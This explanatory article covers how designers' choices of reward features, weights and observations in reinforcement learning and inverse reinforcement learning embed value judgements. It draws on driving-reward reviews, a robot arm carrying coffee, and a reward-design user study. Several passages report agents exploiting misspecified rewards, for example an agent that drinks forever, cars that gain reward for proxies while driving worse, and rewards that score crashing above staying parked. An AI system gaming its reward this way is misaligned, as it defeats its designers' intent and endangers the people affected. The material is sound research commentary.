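# How hand-specified features carry designers' values into robot and reinforcement learning

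## What does a designer fix before a robot starts to learn?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from a numerical score called the reward. The system tries actions, receives reward for the situations they lead to, and shifts toward behaviour that earns more. Engineers train robot arms, driving controllers and game-playing programs this way. A related family of methods starts from what people do and infers a reward that would explain it.

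In both families, people make decisions before any learning begins. They choose the sensors, which determine what the machine can measure. Very often they also write a short list of quantities, such as speed or the distance to an obstacle, and specify that the reward depends only on those quantities. Each quantity is a *feature*, a number that a program computes from a situation or from a whole stretch of motion. The *designer* is whoever makes these choices, and may well not be the person who later uses the robot or stands next to it.

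The list of features matters morally as well as technically, because learning usually adjusts only how much each feature counts. If no feature measures how close a robot comes to someone's face, adjusting the others can at best make the robot keep its distance by accident.

### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe the setting as a Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some *state*, which for a robot arm might be its joint angles and the positions of nearby objects. The machine takes an *action*, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states the machine passes through.

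A real machine has only measurements of the state, and the set of measurements it can receive is its *observation space*. The basic formalism leaves out the difference between the state and its measurements. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) include it in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, using the example of a self-driving car. A human driver may judge the road by its meaning, while the car has only distance sensors and cameras.

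The reward function R assigns a number to each state, and the machine's objective is the total reward over time. The designer usually makes later reward count for less by picking a discount factor γ (gamma), at least 0 and below 1, and multiplying the reward at step t by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10, while a single reward of 1 after twenty steps adds about 0.12. The best policy is the one with the highest average discounted total.

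### The linear reward

Nothing so far restricts R. In principle it could be an enormous table with one entry per state, but nobody can fill in such a table for an arm that moves continuously through space. So designers commonly assume a simpler form:

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Here φ (phi) is the list of k features, called the *reward basis*, and w is the list of *reward weights*, which set how much each feature counts. A negative weight makes a feature something to avoid. The designer fixes φ before learning starts, and the learning algorithm then fits w.

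Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use highway driving to explain why this division of labour looks so natural. A driver can easily list what matters: a safe following distance, staying away from the curb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, not changing lanes too often, and perhaps a mild preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but they did not believe they could write down how much weight each factor should get. So they had an algorithm learn the weights from demonstrations and left the designer to list the factors.

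A linear reward can still depend on the state in non-linear ways, because each feature can be any function of the state, including one with squares, thresholds or sudden jumps. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) defends linear rewards partly on this ground, repeating an older argument that the basis can absorb the non-linear parts. The main restriction is that the reward can only combine the features the designer listed in φ. Changing the weights does not change those features or any thresholds inside them.

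The form also permits a convenient piece of algebra. A policy's value is the average discounted sum of its rewards. Replace each reward with w · φ(s), and the weights come out of the sum, because they are the same at every step:

value of π = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)] = w · E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w · μ(π)

Here π is the policy, E is the average over random outcomes, and μ(π) lists the policy's *feature expectations*, which are the average discounted totals the policy produces for each feature. Two policies with the same feature expectations get the same score whatever the weights, even if they look very different to an observer.

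### Working back from behaviour to reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour roughly maximises it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell analysed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and the main difficulty they identified is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, as Jordan Alexander points out in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), so it fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell proposed choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. For very large state spaces, they wrote the reward as a weighted sum of feature functions and fitted only the weights, so fixed features have been part of IRL from early on.

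Abbeel and Ng got around the ambiguity by matching the expert's feature expectations instead of recovering the expert's actual reward. For any true weights of length at most 1, the difference in value between a learned policy and the expert's cannot exceed the distance between their feature expectations, so a policy that nearly matches the expert's feature expectations has nearly the same value. The algorithm repeatedly finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin drops below a set tolerance.

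They tested this on a simulated highway with fifteen features. Five indicated which lane the car was in, or which side of the road it had driven off, and ten encoded the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" one that put avoiding collisions first and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced every style, judged by eye, and the weights it learned mostly made sense. Collisions got a weight of about −0.08 for the nice driver and +0.23 for the nasty one.

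Different weightings of the same fifteen features can therefore represent opposite intentions, but only about what those features measure. Abbeel and Ng's list of what drivers care about included not changing lanes too often, which no weighting of these features can represent.

They acknowledge this dependence, stating that if the true reward differs from the best weighted sum of features, performance falls short of the expert's by at most an amount proportional to the largest difference in any state. This bound is reassuring when the features omit something minor, but much less so when they omit something a person cares about a great deal. They also note that a separate feature for every pair of state and action could express any reward, though this would lose the compactness that made features attractive.

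Matching feature expectations leaves an ambiguity of its own, since many different mixtures of behaviour produce the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved it by taking the most spread-out probability distribution over paths that still matches the demonstrated totals. When actions have predictable results, that distribution has a simple form:

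P(path) ∝ exp(w · f(path))

where f(path) adds up the features along the path. Equally good paths are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely. To fit the weights, the algorithm adjusts them until the feature totals that the model predicts equal the ones that people produced.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to over 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, but they described each path with only 22 features. These were the miles driven on each category of road, by type, speed and number of lanes, and counts of five kinds of transition, such as left turns and hard rights. On held-out trips, the predicted route shared about 79% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72% for a model that chose the fastest route. The researchers assumed that drivers were trading off time, safety,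 stress, fuel and maintenance. The learned reward could reflect stress only to the extent that stress correlated with the road categories and turns. By 2022, a later variant, maximum causal entropy IRL, had become the most popular formulation of IRL (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

### People as noisy optimisers

Taken as a description of human beings, the exponential formula becomes the *noisy-rationality* model. People tend to act on their preferences but slip, and costly slips are rarer than cheap ones. Robotics researchers usually add one more number, β (beta), a confidence parameter:

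P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β × w · φ(trajectory))

When β is 0, every trajectory is equally likely, so the person is effectively choosing at random. As β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the best trajectory approaches 1. If one trajectory scores one point more than another, a person is about 2.7 times as likely to take it at β = 1 and about 20 times as likely at β = 3.

The formula lets a robot use behaviour as evidence about the weights. The robot starts with a probability distribution over candidate weights, receives a demonstration, and shifts probability toward the weights that make the demonstration likely. The candidates form the *hypothesis space*, the set of all reward functions the learner can consider. With a fixed basis, this means all the settings of the weights. Other kinds of feedback can be used in the same way. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for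 Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats demonstrations, comparisons, emergency stops and physical corrections as evidence that a person prefers one trajectory to another.

Many methods set β in advance, which fixes how much any human input should change the weights. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) instead use a separate β for each feature, because someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may not be watching how close it passes to a laptop.

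### An arm, a cup of coffee and a laptop

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, ran an experiment in which all of these pieces are visible at once. They recruited twelve people to guide a seven-jointed robot arm by hand. The arm held a cup of coffee, and the participants moved it from the upper shelf of a cupboard, across a laptop, to a point just above a table. The reward basis had three features:

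| Feature | What the program adds up along the trajectory |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | squared velocity |
| Distance to table | distance from the table |
| Distance to laptop | how far the arm intrudes into a sphere of radius L around the laptop; zero outside it |

The researchers worked with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and summed them without a discount. The weights on efficiency, table and laptop could each be 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers then scaled every set of weights to length 1, because doubling all the weights and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged, so β has no meaning until the scale is fixed. Nineteen distinct settings remained, and these made up the whole hypothesis space.

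In one condition, Bobu and colleagues asked participants to keep the robot's hand away from their own bodies so that it wouldn't spill coffee on their clothes. None of the nineteen settings expresses this preference. Distance to the person's body is a *missing feature*, something people care about that no feature in the reward basis expresses. The researchers left it out to study what a robot infers when a feature is missing.

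In the paper's companion experiments, where people pushed the moving arm, the researchers assumed that the system knew where the person was, and the motion planner avoided collisions with them. But the reward had no term for the arm coming close to the person.

### Why people write features by hand

The most obvious reason to fix features in advance is that the robot then needs less data. In Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, the number of demonstrations needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features and does not depend on the number of states. On a simulated grid of 128 by 128 squares, which they grouped into 64 regions with one feature each, their algorithm approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. It needed fewer still when they told it in advance which regions carried reward. Even *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which sets out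 to overcome the limits of linear models, says that predetermined features generalise better than a direct mapping from states to rewards and let a learned reward carry over to new scenarios. Few people will guide a robot arm through a thousand demonstrations, and Bobu and colleagues warn that richer hypothesis spaces need much more data, and more varied data.

Speed also matters. A *correction* is a person's intervention while the robot acts, such as a push on its arm, and it is most useful if the robot responds during the same motion. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) builds on work that does this by updating weights during the task. Updating them fast enough is hard even with a handful of features. Bobu and colleagues found the full probabilistic update too slow for continuous weights and had to approximate it, and the trajectory planner still could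 not reach the 60 cycles a second they wanted.

Named features also make what a robot learns easier for people to understand. Merker and colleagues built a system that searches for features whose values vary widely across demonstrations, a sign that the person may not have been attending to them, and generates questions about them for the person. A typical query is "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop." A program can fill in that template only if the feature has a name. Names help engineers too, since anyone can read a negative weight on collisions and see roughly what it will do.

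These are good reasons to use the linear form, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) still uses it. The paper takes a list of candidate features as given, whether a person wrote it, a program learned it or a language model supplied it. But the linear form needs less data because the list is short, so a designer always has some reason to leave out another feature.

### Telling the designer's choices apart

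A robot can behave badly for reasons other than its features. Its weights may be wrong. Abbeel and Ng report that engineers often adjust weights by hand until the behaviour looks right. A bad weight can embody a bad value judgement, but feedback can change it. The discount factor, γ, affects how much the distant future counts, but not which things count. A robot with a very low γ may neglect a spill twenty steps away even though it has a feature for spills. The training algorithm can also fail to find the policy that the reward favours.

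Choosing the observation space and the reward basis is different from setting the weights, because it determines what can be weighted. Recent work on reward design makes a similar distinction. Shi and Knox first select the reward terms and then fit their weights, using separate mathematics for each step. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes earlier methods that alternate between refining the features with the weights fixed and refining the weights with the features fixed.

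A designer can sort the cases by imagining that the robot optimises perfectly and that the weights can take any values. If some setting of the weights produces the behaviour the person wants, the basis is good enough for that task and the fault lies elsewhere. If no setting does, the designer can check whether the missing quantity could be computed from the robot's measurements. For the coffee-carrying arm it could, given the person's position, so the gap is in the reward basis. If the system had had no way to locate the person, the gap would have been in the observations, and a new reward feature that depended on the person's position could not have been computed.

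The radius L around the laptop is part of the feature, so the designer fixes it before the robot starts to learn. L is easy to mistake for a learned weight because it is a single number, and the owner of an expensive laptop might well want it larger. Raising the weight increases the penalty for each intrusion into the sphere but doesn't change the sphere's size.

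## How does a reward function carry its designer's values?

A designer who turns a list of concerns into numbers that a program can add up decides at each step what matters, perhaps without noticing. The radius around the laptop is a small example. "Values" here means the rankings built into a reward, for instance that arriving late is worse than braking hard. A reward can contain a ranking that its designer would reject on reflection.

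Driving is the best example of how a reward function carries its designer's values, because researchers have published many reward functions for driving and most people have opinions about how a car should behave.

### Four ways to take a position

The simplest way a reward function carries its designer's values is by leaving something out, which gives it a weight of zero. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists the outcomes that a drive affects: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on people and things outside the car. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) has four terms: progress along the lane, speed, a penalty for distance from the lane's centre, and a final bonus for finishing or penalty for crashing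 or leaving the road. No term measures how the ride feels, or how close the car passes to a cyclist it does not hit. If the cyclist is near the edge of the lane, the car loses reward for moving off-centre to leave more room, so it has an incentive to leave only as much room as it needs to avoid a crash.

A designer can also merge two things into one feature, which makes them interchangeable. The same reward has a single penalty for any collision. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) cites a dozen papers with such a penalty, and notes that it is the same for a minor bump at low speed as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some designers split the penalty. CIRL, a 2018 driving system, subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian and 50 for hitting anything else, such as a tree, but it still penalizes denting a car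 door as much as injuring a person.

Omitting a feature and merging two features both restrict the weights a reward function can use. Suppose a list has one feature for people hit, φ₁, and another for posts hit, φ₂. Replacing them with a merged feature φ₁ + φ₂ with weight w contributes wφ₁ + wφ₂ to the reward, which forces the two weights to be equal. Leaving out φ₁ forces its weight to be zero.

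The formula for a feature determines how harms to different people are combined. Suppose a feature penalises a car for intruding into a one-metre zone around each pedestrian. On one route the car intrudes by 10 centimetres on each of ten people, and on another by 90 centimetres on one person. If the feature adds up the intrusions, the penalty is 1.0 for the first route and 0.9 for the second, so the car should take the second and frighten one person. If the feature uses the largest intrusion, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.9, so the car should take the first and mildly bother ten people. The programmer's choice between the sum and the maximum therefore decides when many small harms outweigh a large one, which philosophers have long debated.

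Thresholds also carry a designer's values. *Jerk* is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), the comfort term counts any jerk below 2 metres per second cubed as zero, so an hour of jolts at 1.9 gets the same comfort penalty as a perfectly smooth ride.

Even a simple proportional feature can be wrong. Knox and colleagues consider rewarding a taxi for the fraction of the route it completes. A service that always drops passengers off halfway would then score the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the other half before they start. The researchers would much prefer the second service for their own commutes.

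Lastly, a reward function carries its designer's values through the scale of its terms, which determines how much of one outcome offsets another. CIRL's reward gives the car points equal to its speed in kilometres per hour at every time step, ten times a second. At 60 km/h, the car makes up the 100-point penalty for hitting a pedestrian in about a sixth of a second of driving. Another reward function that Knox and colleagues describe gives 0.5 for each overtaking manoeuvre and subtracts 10 for a crash, so twenty overtakes offset one crash. Double counting also changes these trade-offs. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair bills, damage to the car counts twice and injury to a pedestrian counts once.

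Exchange rates of this kind have ordinary uses. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, and it uses such figures to decide how much to spend on small reductions in risk. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest expressing every term of a driving reward in money. People can look up the department's figure and argue with it, but CIRL's reward doesn't state its rate of one pedestrian per sixth of a second. A reader has to work that out from the speed term, the collision term and the length of a time step.

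Unlike the other three, scale can be corrected by feedback on the weights, at least within the range the designer allows. In the coffee-carrying experiment, for instance, the few weights allowed could not make the laptop count three times as much as the table.

### Nineteen driving rewards under inspection

To see how common such problems are, Knox and colleagues collected every paper on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving that they could find in top robotics and machine-learning venues. They found 13 and added six from respected venues that focus on driving. They arbitrarily chose ten of the 19 as "focus" papers and tried to reconstruct their reward functions completely, usually by writing to the authors. They then applied eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first four indicates a fault in the reward function, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

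| Check | What it looks for | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for behaviour thought to help, mixed in with reward for outcomes | 13 of 19 |
| Preference order | A worse drive scoring higher than a better one | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | Accepting more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns reward | No catastrophic case; one milder one |
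| Missing attributes | Outcomes with no term | No count |
| Redundant attributes | The same outcome counted twice | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Adjusting the reward until training goes well | 8 of 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward, discount factor, time step or stopping rules | 9 of 10 |

*Reward shaping* means adding extra reward to guide learning, usually because the outcome that matters comes late or rarely. The shaped rewards in the review encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, to overtake, and to steer straight at all times. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving erratically. The researchers advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." A trade-off between two outcomes that people care about, such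 as fuel and safety, can leave everyone better off. Lane-centring is usually only a sign of good driving, and a car that optimises for it strongly enough can gain reward while driving worse. One team in the review reported that its racing cars took poor lines because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as shaping takes judgement, but their check on preference order takes much less. It compares a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone prefers the parked car. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox shows how easily a sensible-looking reward can reverse this preference. If the car earns +1 for each of four steps of progress and then −1 for crashing, the crash scores +3 and staying parked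 scores 0. The researchers estimate that CIRL's reward gives the crashing drive 16,900 points and the parked car none. Of the nine focus papers that allowed the comparison, seven had rewards that ranked the crash higher. One of these seven was for a racing video game, where crashing is less of a concern, and excluding it leaves six out of eight.

A reward can put these outcomes in the right order and still accept far too much risk. Suppose a successful trip scores 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A car that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time averages 4 points per trip, so the reward favours driving. Knox and colleagues use this to measure a reward's implied tolerance for crashes, by finding the success rate p at which driving and staying parked score the same:

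score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

Their clearest example is a reward for crossing intersections, which Isele and colleagues published in 2018. It takes off 0.01 at every step of 0.2 seconds, takes off 10 for a collision and adds 1 for getting across. A successful crossing of four seconds scores 0.8. A crash halfway scores −10.1, and a car that sits still until the 20-second time limit scores −1. Putting these into the formula:

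−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), so p = 9.1 / 10.9 ≈ 0.83

Driving therefore scores higher than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six, or once every 0.11 kilometres, since a crossing is about 20 metres long. The other reward that ranked the outcomes correctly breaks even at p = 0.96, or one crash every 1.02 kilometres. Knox and colleagues compared these figures with a rough estimate of the crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Even under the stricter reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers would still score higher than a parked one.

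One crash in six crossings is a fairer measure than kilometres per crash, because this task consists entirely of crossing intersections and most human driving is easier. The rate is still appalling. It also depends on details that look administrative rather than safety-related, such as the time limit. Isele and colleagues used a 60-second limit for intersections with blocked views, which lowers the parked car's score from −1 to −3. If nothing else changes, the break-even point falls to 0.65, or about one crash in three attempts. With a longer limit, the car can therefore crash more often before staying parked scores better.

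The calculations describe what each reward would favour if a learner optimised it perfectly, not how the trained cars drove. These were research projects, and most also judged their cars by other measures. The review is evidence of what designers write down when nobody checks the implied rankings, but not that anyone thought one crash in six was acceptable.

Later reviews suggest that habits have changed little, though these reviews cover some of the same papers. Abouelazm and colleagues found that most papers add up their reward terms without weighting them by importance. Nine papers had no comfort term, and the rewards consistently ignored fuel and other costs. None adapted the reward to its context, such as the weather or local driving customs. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that use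 CARLA, a popular driving simulator. Collision penalties, speed control and distance from the lane's centre were among the most common terms, so terms that Knox and colleagues criticised as shaping are now close to standard. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) recommends that designers define success first and then add only the terms they need, because extra terms can conflict and obscure the main task.

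### How experts arrive at such rewards

A reward function carries its designer's values partly because people often write it by trial and error. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had started with a weighted sum, trained a car on it, watched the result, and changed the weights or features until they were satisfied. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward this way.

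They then studied what this process does, using a small game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to be not hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A reward function in this game is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Unlike driving, the game has a definite correct measure of success, so the researchers could compare any reward function with it.

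In the first experiment, the researchers trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the rewards again. If some rewards were better than others whatever the settings, the rankings should have been similar. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the rankings was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing how fast the agent learned gave a correlation of 0.11. They also tried 107 rewards with four different algorithms, and the highest correlation between any two algorithms was 0.25. One reward led to a score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another.

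These results make tuning reward weights by trial and error look much less trustworthy. When a designer changes a weight and the agent improves, the new weight may suit the algorithm rather than the task. The relative weights of comfort and speed in a published reward could therefore reflect what made one training run go smoothly.

For the second part, Booth and colleagues watched 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning design a reward for the game. Most were PhD students; the rest were master's students, advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings while talking aloud, and the ten best entries earned a bonus. They tried about four rewards each on average. 53% submitted an invalid reward, meaning that for at least some positions of the food and water, an agent that perfectly maximised it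 would not play the game as well as possible. Among the 22 who had tried several rewards and whose final one worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. They had passed over an earlier reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

The recordings show that the invalid rewards arose because most participants (83%) rated each situation by how good it seemed and used the ratings as rewards. One participant gave +1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, −0.35 for being thirsty but fed, and +0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. An agent collects reward at every step, so although each number looks reasonable, the agent's best plan under this reward is to stand by the water and drink forever. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

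The study used only one toy game, and an hour is a short time. Professional designers have more time, but their tasks are harder and usually have no correct answer to check against. Still, the study shows that a reward can encode a ranking that nobody holds. None of the 30 wanted an agent that drank forever, so a reward shouldn't be read as a record of what its designer believes.

Software now automates much of this trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward, trains an agent, looks at the results and revises the reward. Most of the rewards are still weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients.

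### Values or engineering conveniences?

An engineer could accept all of this and still object to the word "values". On this view, the lane-centre term is there because a car that earns reward only on arrival might never reach the destination by chance. The crash penalty is small because a large one can teach an untrained car to stay still, which prevents it from learning to drive. The engineer would call these choices conveniences that a designer with unlimited computing power would drop. Tom Mitchell argued more generally in a 1980 paper that a learner with no assumptions beyond its training examples cannot generalise to new cases, because it has no basis for choosing among the many rules that fit those examples. The engineer could conclude that every designer has to build in some assumptions, and that calling them value judgements makes the term too broad to be useful.

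Mitchell's argument is sound, but it shows only that a learner needs some assumptions, not which ones. A designer can still choose to include a feature for cyclists. A technical motive also doesn't make the result neutral. If a designer leaves out a comfort term to speed up training, a passenger thrown forward by a hard stop is still harmed. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 paper on bias in computer systems counts unfairness as bias even if no one intended it, including when it comes from technical constraints or from a change in how people use a system.

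Some evidence suggests that the terms designers add to make learning easier aren't always necessary. In Booth and colleagues' game, every available algorithm could learn from the plain measure of success, yet 97% of participants shaped their rewards anyway. Driving is a harder task. In *CaRL* (2025), researchers trained cars on a much simpler reward, which the cars earned only for completing the route and which was reduced while they broke a rule such as the speed limit. With 256 examples in each learning update, this reward did worse than an established driving reward with many terms. With 1,024 examples it did better, so the extra terms were no longer needed.

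A designer can also keep a learning aid from becoming part of the goal. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car's driving improves. Booth and colleagues recommend defining one reward to state the task and another to help the agent learn it. Some forms of shaping have been proven, under stated assumptions, to leave the best policies unchanged, so a perfect learner would end up with the same behaviour without them. None of the eight focus papers with shaped rewards separated the shaping from the task or offered such a guarantee.

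For everything else, a workable test is whether people with different interests would want the choice made differently. If they would, it is a value choice, whatever the designer's reason for it. The jerk threshold is a value choice because a commuter in a hurry and a passenger with a back injury would set it differently. The same is true of how the reward function adds up intrusions on pedestrians. Shaping that provably leaves the best behaviour unchanged is not a value choice, because only the engineer has a stake in it.

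Designers sometimes recognise that users want different things. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a car that lets passengers choose between a setting for arriving quickly and one for a comfortable ride. The reward for fast driving also includes a large crash penalty and terms for traffic rules, whose numerical values came from what the paper calls "empirical fine-tuning". Those values also affect pedestrians, who cannot choose a setting.

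People also seem to disagree more about how a machine should do something than about whether it succeeded. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated videos of simulated robots. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for whether a robot had completed its task, but only 0.54 for whether it had done so in a natural way. Two people are a tiny sample, but if even colleagues with no personal interest in the outcome differ about manner, a feature that rewards a particular manner deserves a closer look than one that rewards finishing.

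The test can catch choices that look purely technical. CIRL rewards speed at every time step but penalizes a crash only once. If an engineer halved the time step and changed nothing else, the car would collect twice as much speed reward over the same trip, and the crash penalty would count half as much relative to that reward. Passengers and pedestrians have good reason to care about this tradeoff between speed and crashes, even though the length of a time step doesn't matter to them. Nine of the ten focus papers left out some detail of this kind.

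However, the test misses values that everybody shares. Passengers, pedestrians and manufacturers all want a parked car to score higher than a crashed one, yet seven rewards did not score them this way, even though nobody's interests conflicted. Checks like those of Knox and colleagues are better suited to finding such mistakes, as are tools that compare a reward's ranking of behaviour with a person's, such as the metric in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025).

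A reward function also reflects whose interests its designer considers. One of the 19 papers penalised a car for having its turn signal on. A designer thinking only of the passenger might see this penalty as a harmless convenience, but a cyclist behind the car would want the signal.

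## What does the choice of observations decide?

Besides limiting which features a program can compute, observations limit what a machine can do about the features it has.

### Aliasing

A machine chooses its actions from its measurements. If two states s₁ and s₂ produce the same measurements, so that o(s₁) = o(s₂), its policy has to give each action the same probability in both:

π(a | o(s₁)) = π(a | o(s₂)) for every action a

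Researchers call this *aliasing*. No reward can undo it, because a reward only determines which available policy is best, and no available policy treats s₁ and s₂ differently.

Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a medical example in which the effect of leaving out an observation is easy to calculate. Treatment A is better for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and Treatment B is better for everyone else. Suppose a program must choose treatments without a blood pressure reading and earns 1 point for each right choice. Giving everyone B earns 0.75 points per patient. Giving B to a random three-quarters of patients and A to the rest matches the true proportions but earns only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. The best policy is therefore to give everyone B, which is wrong for every patient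 with low blood pressure.

A larger penalty for mistreating those patients doesn't help the program identify them. Once that penalty is more than three times the penalty for mistreating the others, the best policy switches to giving everyone A, which is wrong for the other 75%.

Memory sometimes helps. For example, a robot's speed can be estimated from two successive readings of its position, but not from one. For the patients, memory would help only if something in their earlier readings varied with blood pressure.

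### A missing measurement or a missing reward term

In Bobu and colleagues' coffee-carrying experiment, the reward had no term for the arm's distance from the person. If the reward instead penalised closeness to the person but the arm could not locate anyone, the arm would lose reward for coming too close without being able to tell when it was doing so. Training could at most teach it to avoid the places where people usually stand, even when no one was there.

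Engineers who train robots in simulation can easily write a reward that depends on something the robot cannot measure, because the simulator holds the exact state of everything. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) gives a humanoid robot's policy 47 numbers and lists separately the "privileged" facts that are hard to estimate on the real robot or unavailable there. The reward is the usual weighted sum of terms, but the policy has to act on its 47 numbers, whatever those terms measure in simulation.

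If the reward ignores something the machine measures, the designer can add a term for it and train again. If the machine doesn't measure it, a new term may change the machine's average behaviour, but the machine can't respond to the particular case without another sensor or better use of the ones it has.

How much a missing measurement matters also depends on the goal. *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025) describes a physical experiment in which a program learned to control drag, the resistance that a flowing fluid exerts. Programs trained to maximise drag barely improved without measurements of the flow, and consistently did better with them. Programs trained to minimise drag learned good policies either way, though their results varied more without the flow measurements. Sensors that are adequate for one reward can therefore be inadequate for another,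 so a designer who changes the reward should check the sensors again.

### Experiments on walking machines

In 2020, two groups measured how much observations affect learning in simulated machines that walk, hop or run. Kim and Ha (2020), in *Observation Space Matters*, point out that roboticists had no established principles for choosing observations. For the same one-legged hopper, only one of two popular sets of benchmark tasks included a flag for whether the foot was touching the ground. Wolgast and Nieße (2025), in *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design*, report a similar lack of consensus in reinforcement learning for power grids, where some researchers supply only the minimum needed to calculate the grid's state and others supply every variable.

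Kim and Ha trained machines on four tasks with different sets of observations, ten times each, keeping the reward and actions the same. On the three tasks that involved moving around, the machines learned slowest on average with raw readings from the joints and a motion sensor. Adding just the body's height and velocity helped a great deal. Flags for foot contact made little difference, although they are crucial for some hand-designed controllers.

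Learning slowed sharply when Kim and Ha added the hopper's horizontal position to its observations. To detect such harmful inputs, they trained a policy while randomly blanking some of its measurements, then replaced one measurement at a time with random values from its normal range. With a 10% blanking rate, the policy scored 1,051. Scrambling the hopper's horizontal velocity cut the score to 529, but scrambling its horizontal position raised it to 1,451. The test's results depend on the blanking rate, however. With a 1% rate, the policy scored 2,685, and scrambling the position cut this to 983, which makes the same harmful input look essential.

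They then built a search program that adds groups of measurements and deletes the ones that this test marks as useless. In ten runs on the hopper, it selected velocity nine times and never selected contact flags. The program keeps whatever helps a machine earn its existing reward, which is a problem if the reward is incomplete. For example, if no reward term depended on bystanders, the program would tend to delete a measurement of the distance to a bystander, and a designer who later added such a term would lack the measurement needed to compute it.

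Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, also found that contact flags didn't affect the final score of the hopper or of two other machines. But removing them lowered the score of Ant, a machine with six points of contact with the ground. They also gave a simulated humanoid the positions of its joints in space, which a program can calculate from the joint angles. The humanoid learned faster but ended up no better. Redundant measurements like these can save training time, but they don't remove any aliasing. Height and velocity are different, because a single set of raw readings doesn't determine them.

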